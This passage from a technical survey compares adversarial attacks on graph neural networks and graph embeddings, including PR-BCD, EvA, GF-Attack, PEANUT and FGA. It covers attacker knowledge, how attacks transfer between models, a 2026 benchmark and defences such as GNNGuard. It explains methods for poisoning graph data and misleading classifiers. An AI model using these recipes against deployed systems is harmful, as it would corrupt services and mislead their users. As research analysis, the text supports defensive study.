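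Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring this loss by comparing the damage from the fractional graph with the damage from the final one. Drawing several graphs and keeping the best, as Xu and colleagues did, also helps. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) does this for payment networks, where two accounts can have many transactions between them. The attack keeps the graph on which the model has the lowest area under its precision–recall curve, a measure of how well it finds the rare criminal cases. The attacker therefore selects the final graph using the measure they care about, even though the gradient steps used a substitute.

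Rounding too early can also erase an attack's progress. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a missing link that one gradient step raises from 0 to 0.2. If the attack rounds after every step, the link returns to 0. The paper's own attack lets small changes accumulate and rounds once at the end. The graph version of projected gradient descent by Xu and colleagues also rounds only at the end, although *Attack by Unlearning* presents this as a departure from the standard method.

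### Averaging the gradient

Wu and colleagues dealt with curvature by using integrated gradients, a method for explaining the predictions of image classifiers. Instead of taking the gradient at the link's current value, the attacker averages it over the path from 0 to 1. For a single link, the exact average is

∫ f′(a) da = f(1) − f(0), with a running from 0 to 1,

which is the effect of the whole flip. In practice, the attacker computes the gradient at a few points. In the voting example, the average over the weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 is −0.71, much closer to the true −0.75 than the plain gradient's −1. In the table above, the average is still zero for each link, because adding one link has no effect anywhere along the path. Integrated gradients correct for curvature but not for interaction.

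If the average equals the effect of the flip, the attacker could instead flip the link and run the model once. Using gradients saves computation because one backward pass covers every pair of nodes, but this requires all the entries to move along the path together. Wu and colleagues describe such a path in their text, starting from a table of all zeros or all ones, but their formula scales only the link in question. Moving all the entries together also means averaging the gradient over graphs that look nothing like the real one, including nearly complete graphs.

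Integrated gradients made the attack more effective, though plain gradients had left little room for improvement. The attacks were tested on 100 random targets per graph. After an attack with plain gradients, a retrained GCN correctly classified 4% of the targets on Cora, 6% on Citeseer and 4% on PolBlogs. After an attack with integrated gradients, it correctly classified 0%, 1% and 1%. Wu and colleagues also measured the true importance of links around one target by deleting them one by one. Most links had none, but the plain gradient assigned some importance to nearly all of them. Integrated gradients with 20 steps came close to the true values.

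Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, reduced the computation enough to use the method for general poisoning attacks. In each round, their attack, AtkSE, trains a surrogate, uses the ordinary gradient to shortlist 64 flips, and integrates the gradient only for those, at five points each. It then makes the best flip. Because training adds noise, the attack also adds 0.8 times the previous round's gradient total to the current gradient. Over 500 retrainings, one link had an average gradient of 0.004 and another of 0.007, but their ranges overlapped, so a single run could rank them in the wrong order.

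With 5% of the links changed, AtkSE lowered a GCN's accuracy to 73.7% on Cora and 71.5% on PolBlogs, while Metattack's Meta-Self version lowered it to 75.8% on both. Removing AtkSE's shortlist and integration raised the GCN's accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.3 points across four graphs. Curvature therefore seems to be a modest part of the problem, at least among links already shortlisted using the ordinary gradient. The integration may not be necessary either. AtkSE handles 16 candidates at a time, so evaluating 64 candidates at five points takes 20 gradient computations. Trying all 64 flips directly would take 64 runs of the surrogate and give exact results for its fixed weights. Since a gradient computation usually takes about as long as three runs, the two approaches should take similar time.

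Nettack avoids curvature by computing whole flips exactly, but on a simplified model. In a targeted test on Cora-ML, Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD, using gradients from the actual victim, was slightly stronger than Nettack for every model and budget. An approximate answer for the right model can evidently be worth more than an exact answer for the wrong one. (Ngo and colleagues write that nobody compared PR-BCD with Nettack in the original paper, but they seem to have overlooked this test.)

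### A search without gradients

EvA, the attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, uses no gradients at all. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the best. Each candidate is a list of node pairs to flip, no longer than the budget allows. With the usual settings, the attack works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random lists. Every pair must include at least one of the nodes under attack.
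2. Apply each list to the graph, run the trained GNN, and record its accuracy on those nodes.
3. Keep the best lists. To find parents for new ones, repeatedly draw two lists at random and pick the better one.
4. Cut two parents at random places and join the pieces. Cutting (a, b, c, d) and (e, f, g, h) in the middle, for instance, can give (a, b, g, h).
5. Replace each pair in the new lists with a random pair, with a probability of 1%. The new pair must include an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly.
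6. Return to step 2, for 500 rounds.

The search measures accuracy on whole graphs, so it has no error from curvature, a substitute loss or rounding. It also scores flips in combination, but may still miss the right ones. In the ReLU example, a list with both links would do well, but a list with only one would gain nothing from that link, so the search would have to combine the two by luck.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested evasion attacks on models trained without the test nodes. They followed *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) in leaving those nodes out, because a model that has seen the whole clean graph can appear robust by memorising it. On average across their experiments, EvA caused an additional drop in accuracy of about 11% compared with the best earlier attack.

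Dai and colleagues had already tried a genetic search in 2018, using cross-entropy to measure success. The next table starts from that search and adds EvA's two main changes, first separately and then together. It shows the accuracy (%) of a GCN on Cora-ML, and the GCN's accuracy before any attack was 81.1%. The budget is a share of the links that touch the test papers.

| Budget | Genetic search of 2018 | New mutation (step 5) | Accuracy as the measure | EvA (both changes) | PR-BCD |
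|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80.3 | 76.7 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 73.2 |
| 5% | 78.9 | 72.5 | 54.0 | 53.0 | 66.5 |
| 10% | 76.9 | 68.8 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 58.5 |
| 15% | 75.1 | 65.3 | 44.4 | 37.7 | 52.7 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the figures in the "new mutation" column as those of the 2018 search, so one of the labels must be wrong.)

The choice of loss matters most. At a budget of 5%, replacing cross-entropy with accuracy as the attack's loss lowers the GCN's accuracy by about 25 points, while the new mutation alone lowers it by about six. A genetic search guided by cross-entropy is weaker than PR-BCD even with the better mutation, so giving up gradients does not by itself make an attack stronger.

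The loss can't explain all of EvA's lead over PR-BCD, though. PR-BCD uses the tanh loss, and when Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave EvA a margin-based loss instead of accuracy, EvA did only slightly worse. They suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck in solutions that no small change can improve.

The test set has about 280 papers, and about 1,500 links should touch them, so a budget of 5% is roughly 75 flips. With that budget, EvA changed the outcome for about 79 papers, or about one per flip, and PR-BCD for about 41. PR-BCD also more often raised a node's number of links by over half. It seems to put several flips on the same nodes, whereas EvA seems to spread them out and use more of them on nodes with many links or large margins.

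### Better gradients or more searching?

PR-BCD sometimes did slightly more damage than EvA. When the GCN had seen the whole graph in training, PR-BCD with a budget of 20% lowered accuracy on Cora-ML to 56.1%, while EvA lowered it to 57.4%. On the arXiv graph, with a budget of 1%, PR-BCD lowered accuracy to 66.3% and the basic version of EvA lowered it to 66.9%. A graph of that size has so many possible pairs of nodes that random changes rarely hit on good ones.

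In work posted on arXiv, Akhondzadeh and colleagues improved EvA by splitting the test nodes into groups and attacking them in turn, each with a share of the budget. This lowered accuracy under attack from 66.9% to 61.1% with a 1% budget, and from 63.5% to 47.6% with a 10% budget. The same change made PR-BCD considerably stronger, though still weaker than EvA. PR-BCD's gradients were as approximate as before, so part of its earlier weakness came from the way it searched.

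Attacks on single nodes separate the two influences more clearly. Accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1, so it can't show whether a change has brought the attack closer to success. EvA therefore used the tanh loss here, as PR-BCD did. PR-BCD was better when only one link could be changed, and EvA was better from two links on. With up to ten changes on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 target nodes and EvA on 2. If the targets were the roughly 280 test nodes, these are success rates of about 94% and 99%.

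Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute this pattern to interaction between flips, which can't arise with one flip and matters more with several. That is plausible, but EvA's worse result with one flip also reveals a weakness in its search. A Cora-ML paper has only 2,809 possible flips of its own links, few enough to try them all. EvA can't usefully recombine lists with one entry, and at a mutation rate of 1%, it would try only about 6,000 random links in 500 rounds. Because of repeats, it would miss roughly a tenth of the possible flips. Trying every flip would have been faster and could not have done worse than PR-BCD among direct flips.

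With its usual settings, EvA evaluates 512,000 altered graphs (1,024 × 500), while PR-BCD computes about 600 gradients. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers may not realistically be able to run the model that many times. On their own hardware, the runs are less of an obstacle, because one pass can process many altered graphs in parallel. On PubMed, the two attacks did about equally well when both had the same time limit of under a minute. EvA improved with more time or memory, but PR-BCD hardly did, even when its blocks grew from 500 pairs to 4 million.

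So more computing alone doesn't fix PR-BCD in its present form. But gradients still seem useful for finding harmful links, since PR-BCD does much of the damage with 600 of them. The results suggest using gradients to propose flips and a search over whole graphs to choose among them, much as AtkSE does with its shortlist of 64. Akhondzadeh and colleagues mention such hybrids but did not build one.

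## What must the attacker know, and do attacks work on unknown models?

PR-BCD needs the victim model's gradients, and EvA needs about half a million test runs on the model. Outsiders rarely have that kind of access. Attacks on DeepWalk and LINE need less because the owner will relearn the vectors after the attack. GF-Attack and *PEANUT* were designed for outsiders. GF-Attack, introduced in *A Restricted Black-Box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2020), uses only the adjacency and feature matrices, while *PEANUT* uses the victim's outputs.

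| Attack | Graph | Features | Labels | Trained weights | Victim's settings | Queries | Links it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Whole | No | No | No | T, b, vector length | None | Any except the target pairs |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann, general | Whole | No | No | No | T, vector length | None | Any |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann, one node | Whole | No | Some | No | T, vector length | None | The target's |
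| FGA | Whole | Yes | Some | No, trains a GCN | None | None | The target's, other nodes' or any |
| Nettack | Whole | Yes | Some | No, trains a simplified GCN | None | None | Any at a controlled node |
| Metattack | Whole | Yes | Some | No, trains a simplified GCN | None | None | Any |
| PR-BCD (evasion) | Whole | Yes | Yes | Yes | Architecture | None | Any |
| EvA | Whole | Only to run the model | Yes | No | None | About 512,000 | Any at an attacked node |
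| GF-Attack | Whole | Yes | No | No | Type of model | None | The target's |
| *PEANUT* | List of nodes | No | No | No | None | One, for all nodes | New weighted links from injected nodes |

The rows for Bojchevski and Günnemann omit the number of false pairs, b, because their method divides every flip's score by the same b, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Sun and colleagues do need b, because it shifts every entry of the matrix they factorise.

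### Two meanings of "white-box"

In an evasion attack on a GNN, white-box access means having the trained weights, without which the attacker can't compute the gradient.

To attack DeepWalk or LINE, the attacker needs the graph and the training method, but not the current vectors. Bojchevski and Günnemann assume an attacker with full knowledge of the data and the model, to study the worst case. Chang and colleagues classify the same work as a restricted black-box attack, their most restrictive category, in which the attacker can't access parameters, labels or predictions. Both descriptions are defensible for the general attack. But the version aimed at a single node trains a classifier on labelled nodes, so it isn't a restricted black-box attack.

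The recipe is also easy to guess, as many owners presumably keep the default settings. A wrong guess may not matter much. *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge*, the extended version of Chang and colleagues' paper, tested GF-Attack with several assumed window sizes on DeepWalk models whose actual windows ranged from 1 to 5, and every combination lowered accuracy.

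The term "white-box" is also ambiguous for poisoning attacks on GNNs. Chen and colleagues call FGA white-box when the victim is a GCN, but they retrain that GCN on the altered graph, so the attacker knows the architecture and data but not the final weights. Under the definitions now in general use, this is a gray-box attack in which the attacker has guessed the model correctly.

### Knowing the graph and changing it

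Nearly every attack in the table needs to know the whole graph, even if it changes only a few links. Zügner and colleagues explicitly separate what the attacker knows from what it controls. By default, their attacker knows all the data but can add or remove a link only if it controls at least one of the two nodes. An attacker who controls five nodes in a graph of 2,708 can change the link between 13,525 pairs of nodes, about 0.4% of all pairs. They report that their attack, Nettack, also succeeds when the attacker knows only part of the graph.

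Bojchevski and Günnemann's restricted attack has a stricter rule than Nettack, because both ends of an edge must be available to the attacker instead of just one. If the attacker controls half the nodes, this rule lets them change a quarter of all pairs, while Nettack's would let them change three quarters. Which rule is more realistic depends on the network, since following someone or citing a paper usually needs no consent, but a friendship does.

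Computing an attack can require different access from carrying it out. Chen and colleagues meant the direct version of FGA for people who know little about the network beyond their friends. To choose the links, however, FGA trains a GCN on the entire network, including other people's features and some of their labels. Such a person could carry out the attack, but someone with a copy of the network would have to compute it for them.

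### Training a substitute

Gray-box attacks such as Nettack and Metattack lack the victim model's weights, so they use a surrogate model instead. The surrogate can match the victim poorly, a problem that the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues also examines.

An attacker can build a surrogate without labels or predictions, though Chang and colleagues argue that this is impossible. DeepWalk can be trained without labels, and the contrastive attack CLGA computes its gradients on a GNN trained without them. Labels may also be easy to collect by hand, and Gupta and Chakraborty needed only 10% of the labels to predict the rest well enough for their attack.

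### Attacking the graph filter

GF-Attack avoids the surrogate by attacking a part of the model that doesn't depend on training. Chang and colleagues write many graph models in the form

output = σ( h(S) · X · Θ ),

where S is a matrix computed from A, h is a polynomial and σ is an activation function. The product h(S), called the graph filter, determines how information spreads over the links. All the trained numbers are in Θ. For a GCN with K layers, ignoring the ReLU, the filter is (Â + I)ᴷ, with Â here normalised without the added diagonal entries. For DeepWalk it is the average of the first T powers of P, the matrix of walking probabilities, and X is just a multiple of the identity matrix.

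A good embedding describes the graph with a few strong patterns, so the attack strengthens the weak ones. Its score for a flip, when the victim is a GCN, is

( Σ (λᵢ′ + 1)²ᴷ ) · ( Σ ‖uᵢᵀX‖² ),

where both sums run over the 128 smallest eigenvalues. The attack estimates each new eigenvalue λᵢ′ with essentially the formula that Bojchevski and Günnemann used. Eigenvalues near −1 belong to patterns in which nodes have values opposite to those of their neighbours, and a GCN nearly erases these patterns. With K = 2, an eigenvalue of −0.5 contributes 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. If a flip raises it to −0.4, the contribution doubles to about 0.13.

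The features in the second sum appear to have no effect on how flips are ranked. In the extended version, the vectors uᵢ come from the clean graph, so the second sum is the same for every flip. The 2020 formula uses the eigenvectors of the altered graph, but the algorithm updates only the eigenvalues. In practice, the attacker therefore probably doesn't need X.

The original attack also assumes a number of layers, K. The extended version removes this assumption by showing that the first sum shrinks as K grows when the relevant eigenvalues are negative. The score for a deep model is then a lower bound on the score for a shallower one, so the attacker can choose a large K. The bound can be very loose. For example, an eigenvalue of −0.4 contributes 0.13 when K is 2 and 0.006 when K is 5. The flip with the best bound also may not do the most damage. On Citeseer, however, K = 5 gave the strongest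 attack in most cases.

With a single flip per target on Cora, Chang and colleagues' GF-Attack lowered the accuracy of a GCN by 7.06 percentage points, of DeepWalk by 5.31 and of LINE by 13.27. Random flips lowered each model's accuracy by less than 2 points, but they could fall anywhere in the graph, while GF-Attack always changed a link of the target. Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack lowered DeepWalk's accuracy more than GF-Attack did, by 6.29 points, and a rule based on degree lowered LINE's by almost as much, 12.40 points.

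The extended version used the GCN's score against every victim and retrained them all. DeepWalk lost 9.95 points on Cora and LINE lost 9.74, so the attacker didn't need to know the type of model. These losses aren't directly comparable with the 2020 ones, because the embeddings had different settings. The GCN with fixed weights also lost 4.76 points in the extended version but 7.06 in apparently the same test in 2020, and this difference is unexplained.

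### Injecting nodes after one query

*PEANUT* also calls its attack restricted black-box, but the attacker can read the victim model's output for every node, which Chang and colleagues exclude in their definition. However, the attacker needs no access to the training data and does not change existing links.

The derivation uses a two-layer GCN without ReLU and injected nodes whose features are all zero. In the first layer, an injected node receives a weighted sum of the real nodes' scores. In the second layer, it sends this sum back, multiplied by the same link weights. Suppose two real nodes have scores of 2 and 1, and the squares of the two link weights must sum to 1. With equal weights of 0.71, the injected node receives 2.12 and adds 1.5 to each score, a total change of √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12. The best weights, 0.89 and 0.45, are proportional to the scores and give a total change of 2.24.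 With many nodes and classes, the best weights are given by the top eigenvector of HHᵀ, where H is the table of scores before any smoothing. An outsider can't see H, so the attack uses the victim's final outputs instead.

In this example, the optimal weights are only about 5% better than equal weights. They raise the nodes' scores from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, so the order of the nodes stays the same. The paper acknowledges that a large change in the scores can leave every predicted class unchanged.

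In experiments on Cora, the attack lowered the accuracy of a simplified GCN by 41.6 points when it injected 135 nodes (5% of the graph). Random weights lowered it by 33.3 points, and the best of four earlier injection attacks by 28.3. With 27 injected nodes, the attack lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, less than random weights did. Most of the damage seems to come from being allowed to add fractional links rather than from the eigenvector.

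If the attacker can write directly into the normalised adjacency matrix, two injected nodes reduce accuracy on Cora from 86.9% to 27.7% and the average F1 score over the seven classes to 6.2%. Putting every paper in the same class would give the same scores. If that class contained 27.7% of the papers, its F1 score would be 43.4% and the other six would score zero, which averages to 6.2%. But victims normally compute this matrix themselves, so few attackers would have such access.

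The fractional links are the main practical obstacle. An injected account has a low-weight link to a large share of the network, but a social network has no way to record a friendship with a weight of 0.03. Some systems do use weighted links, such as traffic forecasts that use the distances between points on a road network. In the largest of three traffic networks, with 1,026 nodes, *PEANUT* raised the average error by 2.3 at the highest budget, while a rule based on degree raised it by 6.2.

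An attack's effect also depends on the victim model's design. GraphSAGE, a GNN that averages over neighbours, lost only 3.1 points on Cora with 135 injected nodes, but it lost 54.5 points when those nodes had random features instead of zeros. Removing links between nodes with dissimilar features reduced the simplified GCN's loss under attack to 0.4 points, but lowered its score on the clean graph by 3.4 points.

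### From a GCN to DeepWalk and LINE

The most detailed transfer results of 2018 come from graphs altered by FGA. Chen and colleagues computed the changes on a GCN, then relearned each embedding on the altered graph and trained a new classifier on the vectors. The table gives the average number of changes needed to misclassify a randomly chosen target, with a failed attack counted as 20. DICE, which rewires the target at random, needs labels but no model.

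| Graph | Victim | FGA, unlimited | FGA, direct | Nettack | DICE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 2.54 | 3.21 | 6.09 | 9.13 | 16.99 |
| Cora | DeepWalk | 5.61 | 6.27 | 7.24 | 7.20 | 17.69 |
| Cora | LINE | 5.64 | 6.36 | 7.02 | 7.66 | 18.07 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 5.68 | 6.06 | 7.06 | 7.08 | 14.41 |
| Citeseer | LINE | 5.88 | 6.25 | 6.02 | 7.21 | 15.27 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 9.84 | 10.93 | 10.06 | 12.35 | 20.00 |
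| PolBlogs | LINE | 9.90 | 11.01 | 10.26 | 12.82 | 20.00 |

FGA transfers to other models, but on Cora it needs about twice as many changes for DeepWalk or LINE as for the GCN. DICE, which follows a simple rule about labels, needs fewer changes for DeepWalk (7.20) than for the GCN (9.13), and its success rate rises from 55% on the GCN to 94% on DeepWalk. Direct FGA, which like DICE can only change the target's own links, needs 5.9 fewer changes than DICE on the GCN but only 0.9 fewer on DeepWalk. Most of the gradient's advantage over the label rule therefore seems to be specific to the GCN.

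Nettack needs fewer changes than direct FGA for LINE on Citeseer and for both embeddings on PolBlogs. However, its success rate on PolBlogs is lower. For DeepWalk, it is 75%, compared with 82% for direct FGA.

Some of the apparent transfer is probably noise. On Citeseer, random changes were counted as successful against DeepWalk for 36.5% of the targets, compared with 2.5% for the GCN. The random method spreads its changes over the whole graph, so 20 of them have roughly a 1% chance of involving a given paper. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause of these successes than the changes themselves, and it would inflate the measured success rate of every attack on DeepWalk in the table.

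The changes also disrupted another task, community detection. Chen and colleagues clustered the relearned vectors for a network of 105 books on American politics, in which two books are linked if the same customers bought both. With up to 20 changes, direct FGA moved 89% of the targets out of their community under DeepWalk, compared with 77% for DICE and 5% for random changes. But the network has only 441 links, so 20 changes are a substantial share of it.

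### From embeddings to other models

Sun and colleagues tested whether attacks on link prediction transfer to other models when 200 links are added or deleted. The victim models were DeepWalk, LINE, node2vec, spectral clustering and a graph auto-encoder. Attacks computed on DeepWalk transferred best, and adding links did more harm than deleting them. The DeepWalk attacks may transfer better because DeepWalk's gradient accounts for walks of several steps, while the simplified gradient for LINE treats each link separately.

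The attack was least effective against the graph auto-encoder, which can use node features that the attack left intact. Chen and colleagues also found the auto-encoder hard to attack using its own gradients, so poor transfer between models doesn't fully explain its robustness.

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested only the removal of links. They used their eigenvalue score for DeepWalk to choose the links, then retrained several other models on the altered graph. The table shows the change in F1 score, in per cent. Label propagation passes the known labels along the links. The last column shows the effect on the GCN of choosing the links by eigenvector centrality instead.

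| Graph | Links removed | DeepWalk | node2vec | Label propagation | GCN | GCN, centrality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 250 | −3.97 | −2.04 | −5.78 | −3.34 | −6.33 |
| Cora | 500 | −4.71 | −3.48 | −8.95 | −2.33 | −0.64 |
| Citeseer | 250 | −5.73 | −6.45 | −4.99 | −2.21 | −0.70 |
| Citeseer | 500 | −11.47 | −10.24 | −6.27 | −8.61 | −1.40 |

Every model got worse, but the GCN's results are erratic. On Cora it lost 3.34% after 250 removals but only 2.33% after 500, although the larger set should contain nearly all of the smaller one. The centrality rule did almost twice as much damage as the attack after 250 removals but hardly any after 500. Differences of a few per cent between GCN runs would explain both reversals, and Bojchevski and Günnemann give no margin of error. The evidence for transfer is stronger for node2vec and label propagation, where the attack did more damage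 than the centrality rule in all four rows.

### Why the same links harm different models

Chen and colleagues believe that FGA transfers because many embedding methods, combined with a classifier, have similar decision boundaries. They didn't measure this similarity, which would be hard. A GCN's class scores and DeepWalk's 128-number vectors lie in different spaces, so the two models' boundaries can't be compared in those spaces. They could be compared on the input graph, which both models share. But if "similar boundaries" means that the same edge flips change both models' predictions, the explanation only restates that the attack transfers.

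Chang and colleagues' explanation is that flipping a link shifts the eigenvalues that all these graph filters depend on. But random flips also shift eigenvalues and do little harm, so it helps to know which eigenvalues the models rely on. A two-layer GCN's filter is 1.9² = 3.61 at an eigenvalue of 0.9, where neighbours have similar values, and 0.1² = 0.01 at −0.9, where they have opposite values. For DeepWalk with T = 5, the corresponding sums of powers are 3.69 and −0.75. Both models give much more weight to patterns that neighbours share, which helps when linked nodes are alike and leads to errors when they aren't.

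A simpler explanation is that links between unlike nodes harm any method that relies on homophily, whatever its decision boundary. DICE supports this, since it has no model to transfer from and still works well on DeepWalk. Label propagation learns no weights, yet the removals on Cora harmed it the most. The gradient attack by Sun and colleagues used neither labels nor a GCN, but its top additions to the co-author network also mostly joined unlike nodes.

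Homophily doesn't explain all of the results. PolBlogs has only two classes, so DICE and FGA have the same pool of opposing blogs to link to, but direct FGA fooled DeepWalk on 82% of the targets and DICE on 65%. DICE may have done worse because up to half of its changes were deletions. A rule that only added links, all to a single wrong class, would be a better comparison, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one. The effects of removing links are also harder to explain by homophily. Most links in Cora join papers of the same class, so the centrality rule presumably cut many such links as well, yet it did far less harm to label propagation than the eigenvalue score did.

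A graph with heterophily would separate the explanations better, but Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs all have strong homophily. In the university database that Mara and colleagues studied, links between unlike nodes even helped node2vec. If homophily is the main reason for transfer, flips computed on a GCN should transfer to DeepWalk much less reliably on a graph with heterophily.

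## How strong are the attacks in fair tests and against defences?

Most success rates for these attacks come from the papers that introduced them, each of which used its own victims, targets and budgets. Ngo and colleagues list the resulting problems. The Nettack paper gave no standard deviations, and its data splits aren't public. The FGA paper released no code and doesn't make clear whether its results are averages over several random splits. Few of the papers deliberately chose targets with many links, although Ngo and colleagues overlook that Chen and colleagues attacked 40 hubs with FGA.

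### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark tests seven attacks with the same procedure. For each graph, Ngo and colleagues drew five random splits into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. They tuned every victim and surrogate on the validation nodes, trained the best version of the victim three times, and attacked 50 test nodes that it classified correctly. Ten of these had the most links, ten the fewest, ten the highest margins and ten the lowest, and the other ten were chosen at random. The attacker could flip between one and five links per target. The work took 453,461 training runs, 354,501 of them for tuning.

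The six graphs are three homophilic citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed), two heterophilic networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel), and the arXiv citation graph, which has 169,343 nodes. The undefended victims are GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA (which combines several ways of aggregating neighbours). Every attack that needs a surrogate uses a GCN or a simplified GCN, whatever the victim.

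Besides Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD and SGA, the benchmark includes GOttack, which scores only links to nodes in certain structural positions, and L¹D-RND, a naive baseline that needs no gradients or labels. For each change, the baseline adds or removes a link with equal probability. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the sampled node with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose own and neighbours' features have the largest total.

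The table shows the percentage of Cora targets misclassified by a plain GCN and by GNNGuard, the defence that ignores links between dissimilar nodes.

| Attack | GCN, evasion, 1 link | GCN, poisoning, 1 link | GCN, poisoning, 5 links | GNNGuard, poisoning, 1 link | GNNGuard, poisoning, 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 27.87 | 30.00 | 65.07 | 7.47 | 24.80 |
| Nettack | 29.60 | 33.47 | 63.07 | 7.47 | 28.40 |
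| PGD | 29.33 | 31.73 | 58.53 | 6.93 | 22.00 |
| PR-BCD | 32.13 | 32.80 | 63.73 | 8.93 | 23.87 |
| SGA | 26.27 | 29.33 | 63.73 | 9.60 | 28.13 |
| GOttack | 28.53 | 33.33 | 63.20 | 10.27 | 26.13 |
| L¹D-RND | 13.20 | 15.47 | 34.67 | 6.93 | 19.47 |

Against the plain GCN, the optimised attacks do about twice as much damage as the baseline. Their ranking is less certain, because their rates in the one-link evasion test span only six points and most varied by about four points between runs. FGA's 65% after five flips is well below its 2018 result on Cora, where the direct version fooled every random target with about three flips on average. The benchmark's hubs account for some of the difference.

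FGA took 0.36 seconds to attack all 50 Cora targets with one flip each, while Nettack took 20 seconds and PR-BCD took 159.

### Which attack ranks first?

Ngo and colleagues summarise each attack by its average rank among the seven. In their text, FGA ranks second on homophilic graphs, with an average of 3.10, and first on heterophilic graphs, with 1.92. But they report the 1.92 for both undefended and defended models, and some of their other averages also seem to mix settings. The averages below are calculated from the ranks in their appendix, separately for each setting.

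| Attack | Homophilic, undefended | Heterophilic, undefended | Homophilic, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 6.98 | 2.02 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.88 | 4.22 |
| GOttack | 3.35 | 5.86 | 3.81 |
| PR-BCD | 3.88 | 2.88 | 3.53 |
| SGA | 4.40 | 3.84 | 5.15 |
| PGD | 5.35 | 3.42 | 5.01 |
| L¹D-RND | 6.27 | 3.14 | 4.26 |

FGA keeps its first place on undefended heterophilic graphs. Nettack does worse there than the 5.48 given in the text indicates, coming last in nearly every test. With one link on Squirrel, Nettack fooled the GCN on 1.87% of targets, compared with 62.40% for FGA. GOttack, which uses Nettack's scoring on a shorter list of candidates, also did badly, so the scoring or the restrictions on permitted flips may be the cause.

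FGA's success on Squirrel is weaker evidence for the value of its gradient than the ranking suggests. With two links, FGA fooled the GCN on 65.87% of targets, and the naive baseline fooled it on 64.53%. Linking the target to a popular page apparently works about as well as linking it to the page with the best gradient.

FGA drops to fourth place, level with the baseline, against defended models on homophilic graphs. Ngo and colleagues write that it performs poorly against all defended models, but their appendix lists it as the strongest attack on one of them, ElasticGNN, with an average rank of 2.47. The results on PubMed with the defence NoisyGNN also lower FGA's rank. There, FGA and PGD have a success rate of exactly zero at every budget, while the other five attacks succeed on 18% to 61% of targets. A failed run seems a more likely explanation than perfect protection against only these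 two attacks.

### Surrogates, hubs and large graphs

PR-BCD loses its lead over other attacks when the victim differs from its surrogate, a GCN. In evasion tests on Cora and Citeseer, it was the best attack on the GCN at every budget. With five poisoned links on Cora, it beat Nettack by 0.7 points on the GCN but trailed it by 5 points on GIN, 9 on GraphSAGE and 16 on PNA. Nettack also trains a GCN, but without ReLU, and flips chosen on this simpler model may depend less on the details of any one architecture.

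Tuning the victim model instead of using fixed settings also changed attack success rates, by −16.4 to +19.1 points. The average change, ignoring direction, was 5.2 points, which can easily be more than a new attack's lead over an old one.

The choice of targets matters even more. On homophilic graphs, the seven attacks fooled undefended models on only 5% to 28% of high-degree nodes. On Cora, the average success rate of the three strongest attacks fell from 88% for papers with one link to 61% for those with five and 18% for those with 15. Choosing some targets by degree lowered success rates by 9.8 points on average, and by 15 on PubMed. High-degree nodes were harder to attack partly because the benchmark allows no more flips for a hub than for a small node, whereas Zügner and colleagues had let the budget grow with the number of links. But if an attacker can make only a few flips, well-connected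 nodes are much safer than the usual averages imply.

On the arXiv graph, only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished within the 120-hour limit. FGA and PGD ran out of memory storing their gradient tables, and Nettack took about 21 minutes to choose a single flip for one target. SGA, which uses small subgraphs, took about half a second. It was also the most effective against the GCN, fooling it on 58.7% of targets with five links, compared with 39.3% for PR-BCD and 36.7% for the baseline. On GraphSAGE, PR-BCD did worse than the baseline, with 28.0% against 34.7%. These figures come from a single split, but the attacks rank in the same order on the GCN at nearly every budget.

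### How the defences work

Most links that attackers add join nodes with dissimilar features, so the simplest defence is to remove such links. Jaccard filtering, which Wu and colleagues proposed alongside their attack, scores each link by the number of features its two ends share, divided by the number that either has. It deletes links that score below a threshold, then trains an ordinary GCN. In the small graph of four papers, an attacker might link paper 1, which contains only "neural", to paper 4, which contains only "theorem". The papers share no words, so the link scores 0 and the filter removes it. The real link between papers 3 and 4 scores ½, so the filter can keep it.

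GNNGuard makes a similar comparison at each layer of the network, using the hidden features of linked nodes. It gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes and drops the weakest links. It also carries over part of the previous layer's weights so that the graph doesn't change too abruptly between layers.

Low-rank cleaning needs no features. It splits A into layers ordered by singular value, as in the analysis of DeepWalk, and keeps only the strongest layers. Ten papers that all link to one another produce a singular value of 9, while a lone link between two otherwise isolated papers produces 1. Keeping the strongest layers therefore preserves communities and tends to erase stray links, including genuine ones. GARNET, a more recent version, uses the strongest layers to build a new graph and then prunes its less important links.

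The next table compares nine defences by the percentage of targets misclassified after one poisoned link, averaged over the seven attacks. The row for the undefended GCN averages its results for the same attacks.

| Defence | Main idea | Cora | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | – | 29.4 | 43.8 |
| GNNGuard | Ignore links between dissimilar nodes | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| RUNG | Reduce the weight of links with large feature differences | 18.8 | 12.3 |
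| GARNET | Rebuild the graph from its strongest layers | 20.5 | 26.1 |
| GRAND | Train for agreement between randomly altered copies | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| GCORN | Stop the weights from amplifying small changes | 22.7 | 16.5 |
| Jaccard filtering | Delete links between dissimilar nodes | 24.0 | – |
| ElasticGNN | Tolerate sharp differences across a few links | 25.7 | 22.9 |
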